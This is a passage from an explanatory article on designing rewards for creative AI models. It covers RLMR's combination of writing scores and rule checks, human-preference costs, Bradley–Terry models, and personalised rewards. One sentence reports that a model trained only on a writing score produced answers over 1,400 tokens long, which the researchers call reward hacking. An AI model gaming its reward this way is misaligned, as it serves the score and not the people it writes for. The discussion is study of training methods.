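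When most answers break the rules, this formula can favour the worst-written one. Suppose the two answers that score 8 break the rules and the one that scores 3 complies. With γ = 0.5, the deduction is 6.5 and the scores become 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Only the worst-written answer is now above average, so training makes it more likely. The system discards groups in which every answer breaks a rule or every answer scores low, but it would keep this one. A client with a strict word limit might accept this preference for compliance over quality, but a poet who asked for roughly 14 lines probably would not.

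Liao and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-32B with several rewards. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated the model's writing, and a separate benchmark measured how well the model followed complex instructions.

| Training | Writing quality | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 74.8% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.4% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 83.9% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% |
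| RLMR without filtering of groups | 7.34 | 77.8% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% |

Used alone, each reward improved the quality it measured and harmed the other. With the writing score alone, answers also grew to more than 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, which Liao and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. RLMR did better on both measures than the plain average of the two signals, but the adjusted deduction explains only part of this. Without filtering, RLMR's lead in writing quality was 0.21 points. Filtering, which discards uninformative groups and samples new prompts, added another 0.59. The deduction seems to have contributed more than the filter to instruction following.

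People then compared 200 samples. RLMR's answers won 45.5% of comparisons with the version trained only on the writing score, and 33.5% of those with the plain average. Ties were a separate category, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that RLMR lost. But the text doesn't separate ties from losses in the remaining comparisons, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

The paper's summary instead gives a win rate of 72.75% and doesn't explain how it relates to the other figures. It happens to equal 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, which would be a reasonable way to count ties only if RLMR never lost a comparison. The human evaluation supports a preference for RLMR over the writing score alone, but the lower figures are safer to quote.

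### The cost of judgements

The writing score required 200,000 pairs of texts in which a person had marked the better one. At one minute per pair, marking them would take one person about 3,300 hours, roughly two years of full-time work, and many texts take longer than a minute to read. Arena's 5 million votes would take 25 times as long at the same pace. Checking that a slogan has no more than 15 words needs no such data.

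Some learned scores need much less human rating. ArtifactReward needed only about 200 labelled images, because it started from a vision model that could already recognise limbs and rackets, and because people largely agree that a third arm is an error. ReaLchords avoided ratings by learning which melodies and chords came from the same song. PosterCopilot used an existing model that scores general image quality. The Stanford students replaced human raters with Gemini, which made 1,000 ratings affordable but made the reward depend on Gemini's judgements.

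The data also becomes outdated as training moves the policy away from the kind of work people judged. Arena can collect votes on new models from its visitors, but a small design studio would have to pay for new judgements or check the results by eye.

### One score for many tastes

A reward model trained on many people's choices normally gives each work a single score. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

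probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the two scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer bold posters and 40% prefer quiet ones. The model fits these choices with a gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points in favour of bold. The same gap would result if everyone slightly preferred bold but chose inconsistently, so the score can't distinguish a divided audience from an undecided one.

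Training then exaggerates the majority's taste. He and colleagues use a standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, which multiplies the odds of one output over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. Suppose the starting model makes bold and quiet posters equally often. With β = 1, the trained model would make 60% bold posters. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so 98% of its posters would be bold. Without a penalty, the best policy would never make a quiet one, and two people in five would always get the kind they like less. Collecting more votes wouldn't change this, because it would only make the 60% figure more precise.

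A designer can instead give the reward model information about the user. The Stanford students tried this with four styles of dress, including minimalist and streetwear, and trained a reward model to predict how well an outfit suited each. The policy scored well, but for four of five starting items, it chose the same four additions whichever style the students requested.

They then changed the reward to the score for the requested style minus the average score for the other three. An outfit that scores 0.8 for every style now gets a reward of 0, while one that scores 0.6 for minimalist and 0.2 for the others gets 0.4. They also gave the policy stronger information about the style. For four of five starting items, the policy now chose a different outfit for every style. However, Gemini identified the intended style only 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The differences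 between the outfits were apparently not ones that the judge associated with the styles.

A reward that works for four styles still describes groups of people, and one person may like both minimalist coats and loud shoes. Few-shot methods such as FSPO (few-shot preference optimisation, 2025) work from an individual's own choices. The model receives a few pairs in which that person has marked a favourite, along with a new request, and must infer what they would prefer. Through training on many users, it can learn to adapt to a new one without separate training for each. Real preference data of this kind is scarce, so FSPO uses language models to generate synthetic users.

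Practice on many users matters because a few choices from one person reveal little about their taste. If someone prefers quiet posters and chooses them 80% of the time, the majority of five choices will reflect that preference 94% of the time. But if taste consists of ten unrelated preferences, with five choices for each, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 55%, even after 50 choices. A model that has learned which preferences usually go together can infer some from others, but it may wrongly give an unusual person the tastes of the most similar type of user it knows.

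Wrong examples would also remain a problem, as they were for Le and Song's slide editor. A personalised reward model could learn the wrong preferences from a shared account, or from choices a client made in a hurry.
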